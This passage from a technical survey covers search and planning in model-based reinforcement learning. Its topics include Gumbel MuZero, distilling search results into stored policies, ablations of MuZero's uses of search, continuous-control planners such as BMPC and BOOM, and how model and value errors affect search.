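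When estimates are noisy, it makes sense to give the better candidates more simulations. Gumbel MuZero does this with Sequential Halving, which divides the simulations equally among several rounds and drops half of the remaining candidates after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four rounds of 50 simulations. Each candidate gets about 3 visits in the first round, and each of the two remaining candidates gets 25 in the last. Only the final choice matters at the root, so the program can visit bad moves if that helps it find the best one, whereas PUCT is designed to choose well in every simulation.

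Gumbel MuZero also computes a full policy as the target for training its network. It gives each untried action the average value of the prior policy, so that these actions count as neither good nor bad, and then sets

π′(a) ∝ P(a) exp( σ(q(a)) )

With σ(q) = q/λ, this is MPO's formula. Danihelka and colleagues set 1/λ to a constant times (50 + the visit count of the most visited action), so the prior again matters less as the search goes on. They prove that π′ is at least as good as P if the values are correct.

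On a 9 × 9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pacman, Gumbel MuZero again needed 2, while ordinary MuZero failed with 4 or fewer. Schrittwieser and colleagues had earlier found that MuZero could learn the game with 6. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero in full-size Go, and a Gumbel version of AlphaZero did so in chess. The benefit is thus largest when there are few simulations compared with the number of actions.

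As with rollout, the guarantee requires correct action values. In the Atari game Beam Rider, where the screen does not show everything that matters, Gumbel MuZero did worse when the search values had too much weight relative to the prior. Staying close to the prior can therefore protect an agent from errors in its search values.

### Work since 2025

Weichart used the theory of Grill and colleagues in reverse to derive new selection rules. His method starts from a rule that ignores the prior, works out which penalty the rule corresponds to, and then adds the prior to that penalty. He applied it to a rule that explores an action more when its results vary widely, which gave two new versions of tree search. In his tests, they matched or beat the corresponding versions that ignore this variation, without extra computation.

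Frankston and Howard use π̄ to make the search faster. PUCT needs the result of each evaluation before it can select the next state, so the graphics processor that runs the network is often idle. Their program divides the simulations among actions according to the prior, evaluates all states at the same depth together, and then computes π̄ in every state from the bottom of the tree upwards. In the board game Othello, a search with 1,024 simulations from a single position took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. The program can't redirect simulations towards promising moves, but in three games its networks reached the same quality as those trained with PUCT in about a third of the time.

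They also give an example that shows why it matters to improve the policy throughout the tree. Going left earns 1 immediately, while going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. With a prior that chooses at random, going right is worth −0.5, so a rollout would go left. With about 1,000 simulations, their program computes that the agent will almost always choose correctly at the second decision. This raises the estimated value of going right to 1.98, and the agent goes right with a probability of 98.4%.

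*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) also runs many simulations at once, but still uses the search results to guide them. Under PUCT, parallel simulations that start from the same statistics would all take the same path. The method instead samples actions from Gumbel MuZero's penalised policy, so the simulations take different paths. It matched or beat common alternatives in games such as chess and Go and in simulated robot control.

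A related weakness of Gumbel MuZero is that it applies the same λ to all actions in a state, although a value based on 100 visits is usually more reliable than one based on 2. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives each action its own λ, which grows with the uncertainty of the action's value, so the new policy stays closer to the prior for actions with less certain values. On a 9 × 9 Go board, this made the program 108 Elo points stronger on average over five training runs, equivalent to an expected score of about 65% against the original. Adding a network output that estimates the value of each action raised the advantage to 277 points. The rule is optimal only under particular assumptions, including that the errors in the values are random and average zero.

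*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) applies Gumbel search to tasks with continuous actions by first sampling a small set of candidate actions. Here too, the improvement depends on reliable values and correct backups.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what this kind of search could achieve. Suppose the agent may change its policy only in a set S of states. Finding the best such policy is the same as solving a smaller decision problem in which the old policy acts whenever the agent is outside S. If S contains only the current state and the agent cannot return to it, the solution is the action that a rollout would choose. In the three-state example, the value in A is still 4 if the policy can change only in A, or only in A and B, but it is 10 if the policy can change in all three states.

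## Training a stored policy on the results of search

An agent that discards its search results starts every search from the same base policy, so its improvements don't accumulate. AlphaZero and MuZero train their networks to predict what the search will choose, which gives the next search a better policy to start from. Researchers call this distillation, and they often call the repeated cycle of search and training expert iteration, a name that Anthony, Tian and Barber gave it in 2017.

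### The training loop

MuZero repeats these steps:

1. It plays a game. In each state, it runs a tree search guided by the current network and picks an action according to the visit counts.
2. It saves its observations, actions and rewards, along with the visit shares from each search and the search's estimate of the state's value.
3. It picks saved sequences at random. From the first state of a sequence, it runs the learned model through the next five actions that it actually took.
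4. At each of these steps, it adjusts the network and the model to bring their predictions closer to the saved visit shares, the actual reward and a value target.
5. It plays more games with the updated network.

Playing and training run in parallel. For board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, and the programs playing the games loaded its latest version every 1,000 steps.

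To train the policy, MuZero minimises

−Σ_a π_search(a) log P(a)

where π_search(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to action a, and P(a) is the network's probability for it. For a single state, this is smallest when the two are equal. If the same state appears several times in the data with different visit shares, the best fit is their average.

The value target combines n real rewards with the value ν that the search estimated n steps later:

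z = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γⁿ ν(s_n)

In board games, the value target is the final result of the game. AlphaZero's loop is the same except that it has no model to train. AlphaZero also uses the rules of the game to exclude illegal moves everywhere in the search tree, while MuZero excludes them only at the current state. Deeper in the tree, MuZero relies on the network, which soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training data.

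### Why this is approximate policy iteration

In each round of the loop, search is the improvement step of policy iteration and training the value network is the evaluation step. The rewards in the value target come from games the agent played with search, so the network learns to estimate roughly the return of the search policy, not the return of the stored policy without search. When a later search stops at a new position, the value estimate there already accounts for the agent continuing to search, which a plain rollout does not.

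If the agent ran a rollout search in every state and stored the results in a table, the loop would be exactly policy iteration. In practice, it searches only in the states it visits, which can prevent the policy from improving at all. In the three-state example, suppose the agent starts in A with a policy of always stopping and uses rollouts. The search in A selects "stop", the episode ends, and the agent can learn only to stop in A. The next round is identical. Policy iteration would have corrected the policy in C in its first round, but this agent never visits C.

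Occasional random moves would solve the problem. The agent would sometimes reach C and store "go" there, then do the same in B, and finally in A. This is one reason AlphaZero and MuZero add noise to the search and choose some moves at random during training. A search of depth 3 would also work, because it would take the agent through B and C.

The network is useful mainly because it generalises to states the agent has never searched. Nearly every game of Go soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and the network can still produce candidate moves and estimate who is winning. It also makes repeated improvement practical, because the next search can use the network as its base policy instead of running a full search for every simulated choice.

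However, the network doesn't reproduce the search's choices exactly. If the search always chooses "go" in the three-state example but the network chooses it with probability 0.9, the network's policy is worth 7.96 in state A instead of 10. Such errors can add up over a long episode, because one wrong action may lead to states for which the search provided no training examples.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, give a bound that shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the two policies choose differently with probability at most δ in any state. After t+1 choices, the probability that they have parted ways is at most (t+1)δ, and from then on they can differ by at most 2 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives at most

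2δ / (1−γ)²

For δ = 0.01, the bound is 2 when γ = 0.9 and 200 when γ = 0.99. In the second case, no two policies could differ by more than 200, so the bound is uninformative. A network that has learned only part of a deep plan may even do worse than before, as can happen when a policy takes small steps towards the result of a deep search.

The targets also go out of date, because the saved searches used earlier versions of the network. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old states with the latest network. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, it reached a median score of 731% on a scale where human testers score 100%. The best earlier agent with the same amount of data reached 431%, but it used no model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh targets.

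### Which uses of search matter

MuZero uses search to produce its training targets, to choose the actions that generate its training data, and to choose the finished agent's actions. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) switches these three uses on and off separately to measure how much each contributes.

The experiments used eight tasks. Three were simulated control problems in which the agent had to swing up and balance a double pendulum (Acrobot), make a cheetah run, or make a humanoid stand. The others were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a simplified Pacman game with randomly generated mazes (Minipacman), Sokoban, and Go on a 9 × 9 board against a program that played at a strong amateur level. Each variant was trained ten times per task, and the scores were scaled so that 0 is the score of an untrained network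 and 100 is that of full MuZero.

The most limited variant looked only one step ahead to compute its targets and always chose actions directly from the network. Its median score was 46.7. The table gives the scores of variants that used the full search to compute targets, to choose actions during training, or both. All of them acted without search when tested.

| Task | Search for data only | Search for targets only | Search for both |
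|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| Median | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.3 |

Using search only to collect data or only to compute training targets raised the median by about 20 points, and using it for both nearly doubled the median. Results differed widely between tasks. In Sokoban, an agent that collected data with search but trained on one-step targets solved no puzzles. In Acrobot, where rewards are rare, an agent that used search only for its targets failed to learn. It earned some reward when Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to predict observations, so a poor model was part of the problem.

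Search accounts for only part of the gain over the one-step variant, because that variant's model was also trained to predict just one step ahead, while the other variants' models were trained to predict five.

Using search in the finished agent added the last 10 points to the median. Only Acrobot and Go gained a lot on the table's scale. The Acrobot score rose from 203 to 620, and the share of Go games won rose from 40% to 72%. In Sokoban, the network alone solved 85% of puzzles and full MuZero solved 97%, which cut the number of unsolved puzzles by four fifths.

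### How deep the search needs to be

Hamrick and colleagues then varied the search during training and tested the resulting networks without search. Limiting the depth of the tree made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees did better in Acrobot, Ms. Pacman, Sokoban and Go, but a depth of two was enough for reasonable play even in Sokoban and Go. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the network worse.

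In another experiment, the PUCT rule selected only the first action of each simulation, and the later actions were sampled from the stored policy. This change had no detectable effect in any of the eight tasks except Go. Such a search is close to a truncated rollout. In the other seven tasks, therefore, something close to one-step policy improvement at each visited state, repeated over many rounds of training, did as well as a full tree search.

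More simulations per search generally improved training, but in many tasks too many made it worse. In Ms. Pacman, the agent learned well with only two simulations per move.

### More search after training

After training, an agent can use a larger search than it trained with. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this with MuZero in full-size Go, where each search during training had taken about 0.1 seconds. MuZero's play kept improving as search time increased up to 10 seconds per move, and it performed as well as AlphaZero, which has a perfect model.

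Repeating the test on 57 Atari games gave much smaller gains. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, and then levelled off. The agent already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network.

In Ms. Pacman, the MuZero team varied the number of simulations during training but tested every agent with 50. Agents that had trained with more simulations improved faster. A version of the same network trained by Q-learning, a standard method that uses no search, learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. So in Atari, search helps far more during training than afterwards, which agrees with the results of Hamrick and colleagues.

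Hamrick and colleagues gave their trained agents up to 625 simulations per move in every task except Go. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly, Minipacman got worse, and the median across tasks was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number of simulations. When they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, more search helped in every task except Hero, but the median gain was only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman improved far more, with scores more than doubling at 625 simulations. A better learned model probably couldn't match that gain, because the simulator also reveals things the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

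Replacing the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn and ignores the stored policy's suggestions, made scores collapse in all the tasks tested, and a perfect model did not help. In Sokoban, an agent that tried each of the five possible actions and chose the one with the highest value did far worse than the network's policy alone. The value network seems to be unreliable for actions that the policy rarely takes, and a search that maximises over all actions tends to choose actions whose values it overestimates.

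They also tested whether search helps agents in unfamiliar mazes. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on new mazes of the same type and of a different type. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But these agents still scored far below one trained on the new type of maze, and even with the simulator, scores had begun to fall at 3,125 simulations. Search can make up for a small gap in the network's training, but it relies on the network's estimates of which actions to try and which positions are good.

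### Explaining the small gains

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the network has absorbed the benefits of search. This is what we would expect from policy iteration. Once the stored policy makes the same choices as the search, repeating that search does not change the policy, even if both are far from optimal. The agent that always stops in A is an example.

Absorption explains why the usual search adds little, but not why a much larger search, which could find improvements the network was never trained on, found few in most of these tasks. Another explanation is that the tasks need little foresight. Hamrick and colleagues interpret the success of shallow searches this way, and they warn that popular test problems, perhaps even Sokoban, may not require much reasoning. Still, search during training made a large difference in the same tasks, so looking ahead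 must have been useful then. The two explanations are compatible, because a short lookahead finds most of the available improvements and, after enough training, the network no longer needs it.

Searching with the real simulator instead of the learned model did not produce large gains in most tasks, which suggests that the learned model was not the main obstacle. Model errors do seem to matter in Minipacman, where extra search lowered the score with the learned model but raised it with the simulator, and they may also matter in Ms. Pacman.

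None of these explanations applies to Go, where the network does not fully learn the results of search, searching further ahead keeps improving play, and the learned model is accurate enough to support the deeper search. Go has so many positions, and so much can depend on a single stone, that a network of fixed size is unlikely to store everything a search can work out.

### Training a policy towards a continuous-control planner

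For several years, the leading methods for controlling simulated robots did not train a stored policy on the results of search. TD-MPC2, for example, plans each action with a learned model, but it trains its stored policy to choose actions with a high estimated value rather than training it directly on the planner's choices. The planner uses the stored policy to propose action sequences and to provide the terminal value.

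*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's stored policy with its planner. On an easy walking task, the two performed about equally well. On tasks with a running dog and a running humanoid, the planner performed well but the stored policy performed poorly, and the estimated benefit of planning kept growing during training. The terminal value was therefore estimating the return of a much weaker policy than the one the agent was following.

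Lin and colleagues found that the estimates were also too high for the stored policy itself, by 15% for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controls. They attribute this to the way the agent collects data. An agent that acts on its own value estimates will visit a state it overrates, get a lower return than it predicted and correct the estimate. A planner often finds a better option and avoids the overrated state, so the error remains uncorrected until it affects the agent's choices elsewhere.

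*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* dealt with this mismatch earlier by keeping the planner close to the stored policy. Lin and colleagues object that this restricts exploration. Three methods from 2025 instead move the stored policy towards the planner. The third is BOOM, from *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What the stored policy learns | How it handles old plans |
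|---|---|---|
| BMPC (Wang and colleagues) | To imitate the planner | Plans again for a small sample of old states |
| TD-M(PC)² (Lin and colleagues) | To choose high-value actions that the planner was likely to choose | Uses them as they are |
| BOOM (Zhan and colleagues) | To choose high-value actions and imitate the planner | Gives more weight to actions that now have high estimated values |

BMPC is the closest to AlphaZero. Its stored policy performed almost as well as the planner on a standard set of 28 control tasks, so a robot that has to react quickly could use the policy without planning. On seven difficult tasks, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a good score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

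Wang and colleagues also tested where the gain comes from. Training a policy to imitate the planner did not help when they used it only to suggest action sequences and kept the value estimates tied to the old policy. Performance improved only when they estimated the values of the new policy. In terms of policy iteration, storing a better policy does little for the next search until the agent has evaluated that policy. Gao and colleagues' experiment with AMBI, where updating the critic mattered most, is consistent with this.

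To keep its stored plans up to date, BMPC plans again at every tenth training step for 20 of the 256 examples in the batch and saves the new plans for later use. This replanning covers 0.8% of all examples, compared with about 99% in similar methods, and lengthened training by only 10 to 20%. Performance dropped considerably when Wang and colleagues never updated the old plans.

A stored policy may be unable to imitate the planner exactly if its form is too simple. Suppose the planner sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right, but the stored policy can only represent one main direction with some random variation. BOOM's training rewards the policy for covering both choices, which can put its main direction between them. The penalty in TD-M(PC)² tends to move the policy to one side, possibly the worse one. Zhan and colleagues found that covering the planner's range of choices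 worked better for a running dog, but the alternative they tested relied on a rough approximation of those choices.

Each of the three methods clearly outperformed TD-MPC2 in its own paper's tests on humanoid robots. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) compares all four methods on 13 such tasks and reports average scores of about 360 for TD-MPC2, 530 for BMPC, 670 for BOOM and 670 for TD-M(PC)². Among the three newer methods, BOOM and TD-M(PC)² each score best on five tasks, and BMPC on three. Keeping the stored policy close to the planner therefore seems to matter more than the exact method used to keep it there. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues removed value maximisation from their own method, pure imitation did almost as well on the two tasks they tried.

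On the hardest balancing task, all three methods scored only about 100, no better than TD-MPC2. Boyalakuntla and colleagues raised the score from 98 to 387 with further changes to TD-M(PC)². Their method uses more real rewards in its value targets, lowers the terminal value where several value networks disagree, and imitates actions from successful episodes more strongly. The score varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 255.

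Another 2026 method keeps the search policy and the stored policy separate. In *Q-Learning With World Models*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) train the policy and value function only on real experience, and use the model to search for better actions both during training and in the finished agent. The finished agent has to keep searching to get the full benefit. According to *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), such a search also can't safely move too far from the stored policy, because value estimates learned under one policy become unreliable for a very different one.

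## Errors in the learned model and the learned value function

Suppose the agent in the three-state example has learned a model that is correct except that it predicts a reward of 10 for "go" in C, when the real reward is 0. The base policy always stops. An agent that plans completely in this model goes from A to B to C and receives 0. An agent that runs a one-step search in A still stops there and receives 4. The agent that plans less does better because its simulations from A never reach the false reward.

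If "go" in C really gives a reward of 10, complete planning earns 10 and the one-step search still earns 4. Whether more planning helps therefore depends on errors in the model and, in larger problems, also on errors in the terminal value.

### Models that rank policies correctly

Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, try to work out when search does better than background planning. The first version of their paper starts with a classical case. The searching agent makes one step of policy iteration from a base policy, while the background planner runs value iteration to the end. Call the resulting policies π₁ and π_c. Alver and Precup prove four propositions about which of them earns more in the real environment:

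1. If both planners share a model that ranks the two policies in the opposite order to the real environment, π₁ earns at least as much as π_c.
2. If the shared model ranks them in the same order as the real environment, π_c earns at least as much as π₁.
3. If the planners have separate models, and the best policy in the background planner's model is the worst possible policy in the real environment, π₁ earns at least as much as π_c.
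4. If the best policy in the background planner's model is also the best in the real environment, π_c earns at least as much as π₁.

Complete planning finds an optimal policy for the model, so π₁ cannot score higher than π_c in the model. The real environment either reverses or keeps that order, which proves the first two propositions. The other two hold because no policy can earn less than the worst one or more than the best. In the three-state example, the false reward is a case of the first proposition and the true reward is a case of the second.

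A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well planning will work, because an inaccurate model can still rank policies correctly. If "go" in C gives a reward of 10 but the model predicts 6, complete planning still chooses "go" in every state and receives 10. A model that is wrong about only one reward can also rank the policies in the wrong order, as in the opening example.

The propositions are also hard to apply, because finding out which kind of model an agent has requires knowing what both policies earn in the real environment, and that would already show which planner is better. They are mainly useful for explaining why the better planner might change during learning. The agent that plans less may do better early on, if the model ranks the policies wrongly, and complete planning may do better later, if the model comes to rank them correctly.

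### How much planning, and when

The classical case compares one policy improvement with complete planning, and planning at the decision with planning in advance. The proofs don't use the second difference, and either amount of planning can happen at either time. The table shows what an agent starting in A would earn in the three-state example.

| Planning method | When the agent plans | Earned if "go" in C pays 0 | Earned if "go" in C pays 10 |
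|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | at the decision | 4 | 4 |
| One round of policy iteration | in advance | 4 | 4 |
| Depth-3 search | at the decision | 0 | 10 |
| Value iteration | in advance | 0 | 10 |

The model predicts 10 in both columns. The results depend on how far the agent improves its policy in the model, not on when it does so.

In the 2022 experiments, the searching agent always started from an arbitrary fixed policy and ran 50 simulated episodes to evaluate it, so it never got beyond the first improvement. The background planner kept updating its table until the values converged. This set-up gives the background planner a clear advantage when the model is good.

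In an August 2024 revision, Alver and Precup changed the classical case and reached a different conclusion. The simulations now follow a policy that improves as the agent gains real experience, so the searching agent is no longer limited to one improvement. They prove that this agent and a Dyna-Q agent end up with equally good policies once both models are value-equivalent, which here means that a policy optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. The proof assumes that each agent ends up with an optimal policy for its own model.

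The test used a small gridworld where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Averaged over 50 runs, the two agents performed equally well, and they did so again after the goal moved and both had to learn the new task. So the apparent weakness of search in the classical case came from holding its base policy fixed.

### Simulated experience in a stored value function

Timing can still matter indirectly, because it affects how the agent uses simulated experience. In Alver and Precup's definition, a searching agent uses simulated experience only to choose actions and trains its value function on real experience, while a background planner trains its value function on both.

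A Dyna agent with the false reward of 10 in its model will raise the stored value of "go" in A to 10 through simulated updates. It then goes to C, receives 0 and corrects the model. If it stores its values in a table, further updates will replace the false entries one by one. A neural network may not recover as cleanly, because each update also changes its estimates for other states, and early training on bad data can slow or prevent later learning.

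Alver and Precup tested this with two agents from a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues. The agents share network designs and a learning method. One chooses actions with a five-step best-first search, which extends the most promising branch first, and it trains on batches of 128 real transitions. The other chooses actions directly from its value function and adds 128 simulated transitions to each batch. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small mazes in which the agent sees the grid from above and must reach a green cell. Some mazes contain lava, which ends the episode with no reward.

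In four mazes, with 25 runs each, the searching agent did at least as well as the background planner. This remained true after the background planner's model had become value-equivalent, which fits the idea that the early simulated data had done lasting damage.

Two further tests used mazes with a new random pattern of lava in every episode. In the first, both agents trained on one type of maze and then on its mirror image across the diagonal. The background planner was already worse on the original mazes, and it also adapted less well because its model at first kept producing transitions like those in the original mazes. In the second, the agents were tested on mirrored mazes without training on them. The searching agent did much better at every density of lava tested. It can use search to improve on its stored values in an unfamiliar maze, whereas the background planner acts directly on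 its stored values.

These results depend partly on how the background planner was trained. Systems such as DreamerV2, which train a policy on simulated experience, train the model for a while before using it. Alver and Precup left out this warm-up so that both agents would start planning at the same time. They acknowledge that a warm-up would reduce the harm from bad simulated data, and that a long enough one might prevent it.

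The two agents also differ in more than one way, since one searches when it acts and the other, the background planner, trains on simulated data. The bad simulated data alone could explain the results in familiar mazes. The result in unfamiliar mazes is better evidence for search, although the background planner's weaker value function may explain some of that gap too.

### How prediction errors add up

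The model in the three-state example is wrong in one place, but learned models more often have small errors everywhere. These errors grow when a search feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, which researchers call compounding error. For example, the number x doubles at every step unless a controller corrects it. If the model multiplies x by 2.1 instead of 2, its prediction is 5% too high after one step, 16% after three and 63% after ten.

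A deeper search therefore relies more on the model and less on the terminal value. A simple bound shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model predicts them exactly, and each predicted next state is wrong with probability at most δ. Let ε be the largest error in the terminal value. If the model first goes wrong at step k, it can misjudge the rewards from there on by at most γ^k/(1−γ). Adding this up over h steps, the search's estimate for any plan is off by at most

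γ^h ε + (1−γ^h) M, where M = δγ/(1−γ)²

This is a weighted average of ε and M. M is the bound for a search that uses the model alone and never reaches a terminal value. As the depth grows, the weight moves from the terminal value's error to the model's. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is:

| Depth | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 3.28 |

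Each extra step lowers the bound with the better model but raises it with the worse one. An agent with the worse model would be better off acting on the terminal value with as little search as possible. Like the earlier bounds, these are worst cases.

The bound also treats δ as a constant. In practice, a model is more accurate for some actions than for others, and a search tends to try actions that the agent would not otherwise take.

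### MuZero's model away from its own policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how a model's accuracy depends on the policy it has to evaluate. MuZero's model learns only from data the agent collects while acting with search. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

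The error for a sequence of actions was the difference between the total discounted reward that the model predicted and the total that the same actions earned in the real environment. For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over the first few steps and grew steadily with the length of the sequence. These sequences ran up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, which is how far the agents had run their models during training. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger.

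They then compared every possible sequence of a fixed length, eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern held in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

No sensible agent would choose many of those sequences, so He and colleagues also tested the models on good policies. They saved each agent at different stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the agent's behaviour at another. Every model was most accurate for the behaviour of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different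 rewards.

This seriously limits policy iteration, because the improvement step has to identify a better policy by its predicted value. If the model's prediction for that policy is too low, a deeper search in the same model will not find it. The agent has to improve its policy in smaller steps, collecting new data after each one so that the model stays accurate for the policies being compared.

### How the learned prior limits the damage

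MuZero's prior directs the search towards actions that the agent already favours, which are also the actions for which the model is most accurate. To test the effect of this, He and colleagues ran the search with and without the prior, using either the learned model or the real game rules. They estimated the value of each new state by random play in the model instead of with the value network, so that the network's errors would not affect the results.

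Without the prior, search with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than search with the real rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, it beat the stored policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gains were small compared with those from search with the real rules. It never beat the stored policy in Breakout.

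A good prior helps search find promising actions sooner, even in a perfect model. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior helped more with the learned model than with the real rules, and with the learned model its advantage did not quickly disappear as simulations increased. If the prior only saved time, a search without it should have caught up given enough simulations. He et al. also examined the paths the search simulated for Cart Pole agents early in training. With the prior, the search stayed closer to the stored policy, and the model's errors along those paths were smaller.

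The penalty that Grill and colleagues found in AlphaZero's search therefore also keeps the policy within the region where the model has enough data. This protection weakens as more simulations reduce the weight on the prior, which may partly explain why very large searches lowered scores in some of Hamrick and colleagues' tests.

The problem is less severe for MuZero as people normally use it than the failures without the prior suggest. The model is worst at predicting random play, and MuZero normally uses its value network instead of random play. With their ordinary search, the same agents did much better than their stored policies in all three games. Some of that gain may come from the value network, which the search uses at the end of each path, rather than from the model's predictions.

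Jinke He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the networks a better internal description of each state, and less through search. MR.Q, an agent from 2025, uses a model only to improve its description of each state. It trains its networks to predict rewards and future states, but it acts directly from its stored policy.

### The same planner in two agents

Chang and colleagues tested whether a good model is enough to make search worthwhile. They added the planner from TD-MPC2 to MR.Q, which has a similar design, and also ran TD-MPC2 without its planner. The planner looks three steps ahead. It samples 512 action sequences, 24 of them from the stored policy, shifts its sampling towards the best 64, and repeats this six times. The comparison covered 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, and five from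 Gym, an older set in which scores can run into the thousands.

MR.Q and TD-MPC2 had similar errors overall, both in the model's predictions of the next states and in the planner's estimates of the actual return. MR.Q's return estimates were more accurate than TD-MPC2's on 11 of the 17 tasks. Yet adding the planner lowered MR.Q's score on 16 tasks, while TD-MPC2 scored higher with its planner on 11 of the 12 control-suite tasks. The table shows some of the results.

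| Task | MR.Q: error in estimated return | MR.Q: change in score from search | TD-MPC2: error in estimated return | TD-MPC2: change in score from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stand | 4.0 | −757 | 41.2 | +234 |
| Walker run | 12.5 | −263 | 12.2 | +158 |
| Dog stand | 15.5 | −238 | 3.7 | −349 |
| Ant (Gym) | 137 | +166 | 539 | −1,901 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 208 | −8,395 | 60 | +6,502 |

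In the humanoid task, the agent with a tenth of the error lost most of its score when it searched. Planning also helped TD-MPC2 less consistently than its control-suite results suggest. TD-MPC2 did worse with its planner than without it when the dog had to stand, and in four of the five Gym tasks.

Adding search to MR.Q cut its average score on the Gym tasks from 1.46 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the score of TD3, an older method that uses no model. The two scores come from separate training runs, and the agent with search also used it to collect training data. Search can therefore do harm by choosing worse actions or by changing what the agent learns.

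Chang and colleagues measured the errors on states and actions along the trained agents' own paths. Results from He and colleagues suggest that a model can be accurate there and much less accurate for the unusual sequences that a planner considers, so similar average errors do not prove that the two planners had equally good predictions. The rest of the evidence, however, points to the value function.

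### Why search leads to inflated values

Both agents train their value function towards the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where π is the stored policy. When the agent acts through a planner, the data show what happened after the planner's choice in s′, but the target uses the value of the stored policy's choice. If the two differ, the agent may never try the action whose value it keeps using.

Suppose that in some state the planner always picks an action worth 5, while the stored policy would pick one that is worth 2 but has an estimated value of 8. Every update for an earlier state then uses the 8, as does any search that stops in this state, so the agent keeps heading there. Once there, it searches a few steps further, finds that the overrated action leads to little reward in the model, and takes the action worth 5 instead. It earns less than the 8 it predicted, but because it never takes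 the overrated action, no experience lowers the estimate.

One solution is to use the planner's choice in the target, but each training step uses 256 examples, so the agent would have to run 256 searches per step instead of one. One way to run fewer searches is to replan only a small share of the old states, as BMPC does.

Even without this mismatch, choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates favours those that are too high. If ten actions are all worth 5 and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 6.5 on average. A planner that compares hundreds of action sequences has many more chances to find an estimate that is too high. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) reports that adding tree search to Atari agents that already played at a superhuman level made them worse, because the search reached states that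 the agents had rarely seen in training and for which their value estimates were poor.

Chang and colleagues measured overestimation by comparing the estimated values with the returns the agents earned. MR.Q's estimates were fairly accurate without search but too high in nearly every task with it. Search helped MR.Q only in Ant, the task with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were still much too high in the five tasks where it did better without its planner.

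Chang and colleagues show that these value functions can overestimate even the planner's return. This is surprising because the value functions are supposed to estimate the return of the stored policy, and a search that improves on that policy should earn more than they predict. Lin and colleagues had already found that TD-MPC2 overestimates the return of its stored policy, and the newer result shows that such an overestimate can be larger than the improvement from search.

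### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Overestimation only correlates with harm, so Chang and colleagues tried to remove the overestimation. Their agent, MRS.Q, adds the planner to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates in the training target and as the terminal value of the search.

Taking the minimum of several value functions lowers the estimate most where they disagree. If the errors of ten functions are independent, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.5 below the true value when the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.15 below when it is 0.1. The functions usually agree about actions that are common in the data and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the planner is less likely to choose an action just because one function overrates it. MuZero's prior has a similar effect, but it discourages all actions that the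 stored policy rarely takes, whether or not their values are uncertain.

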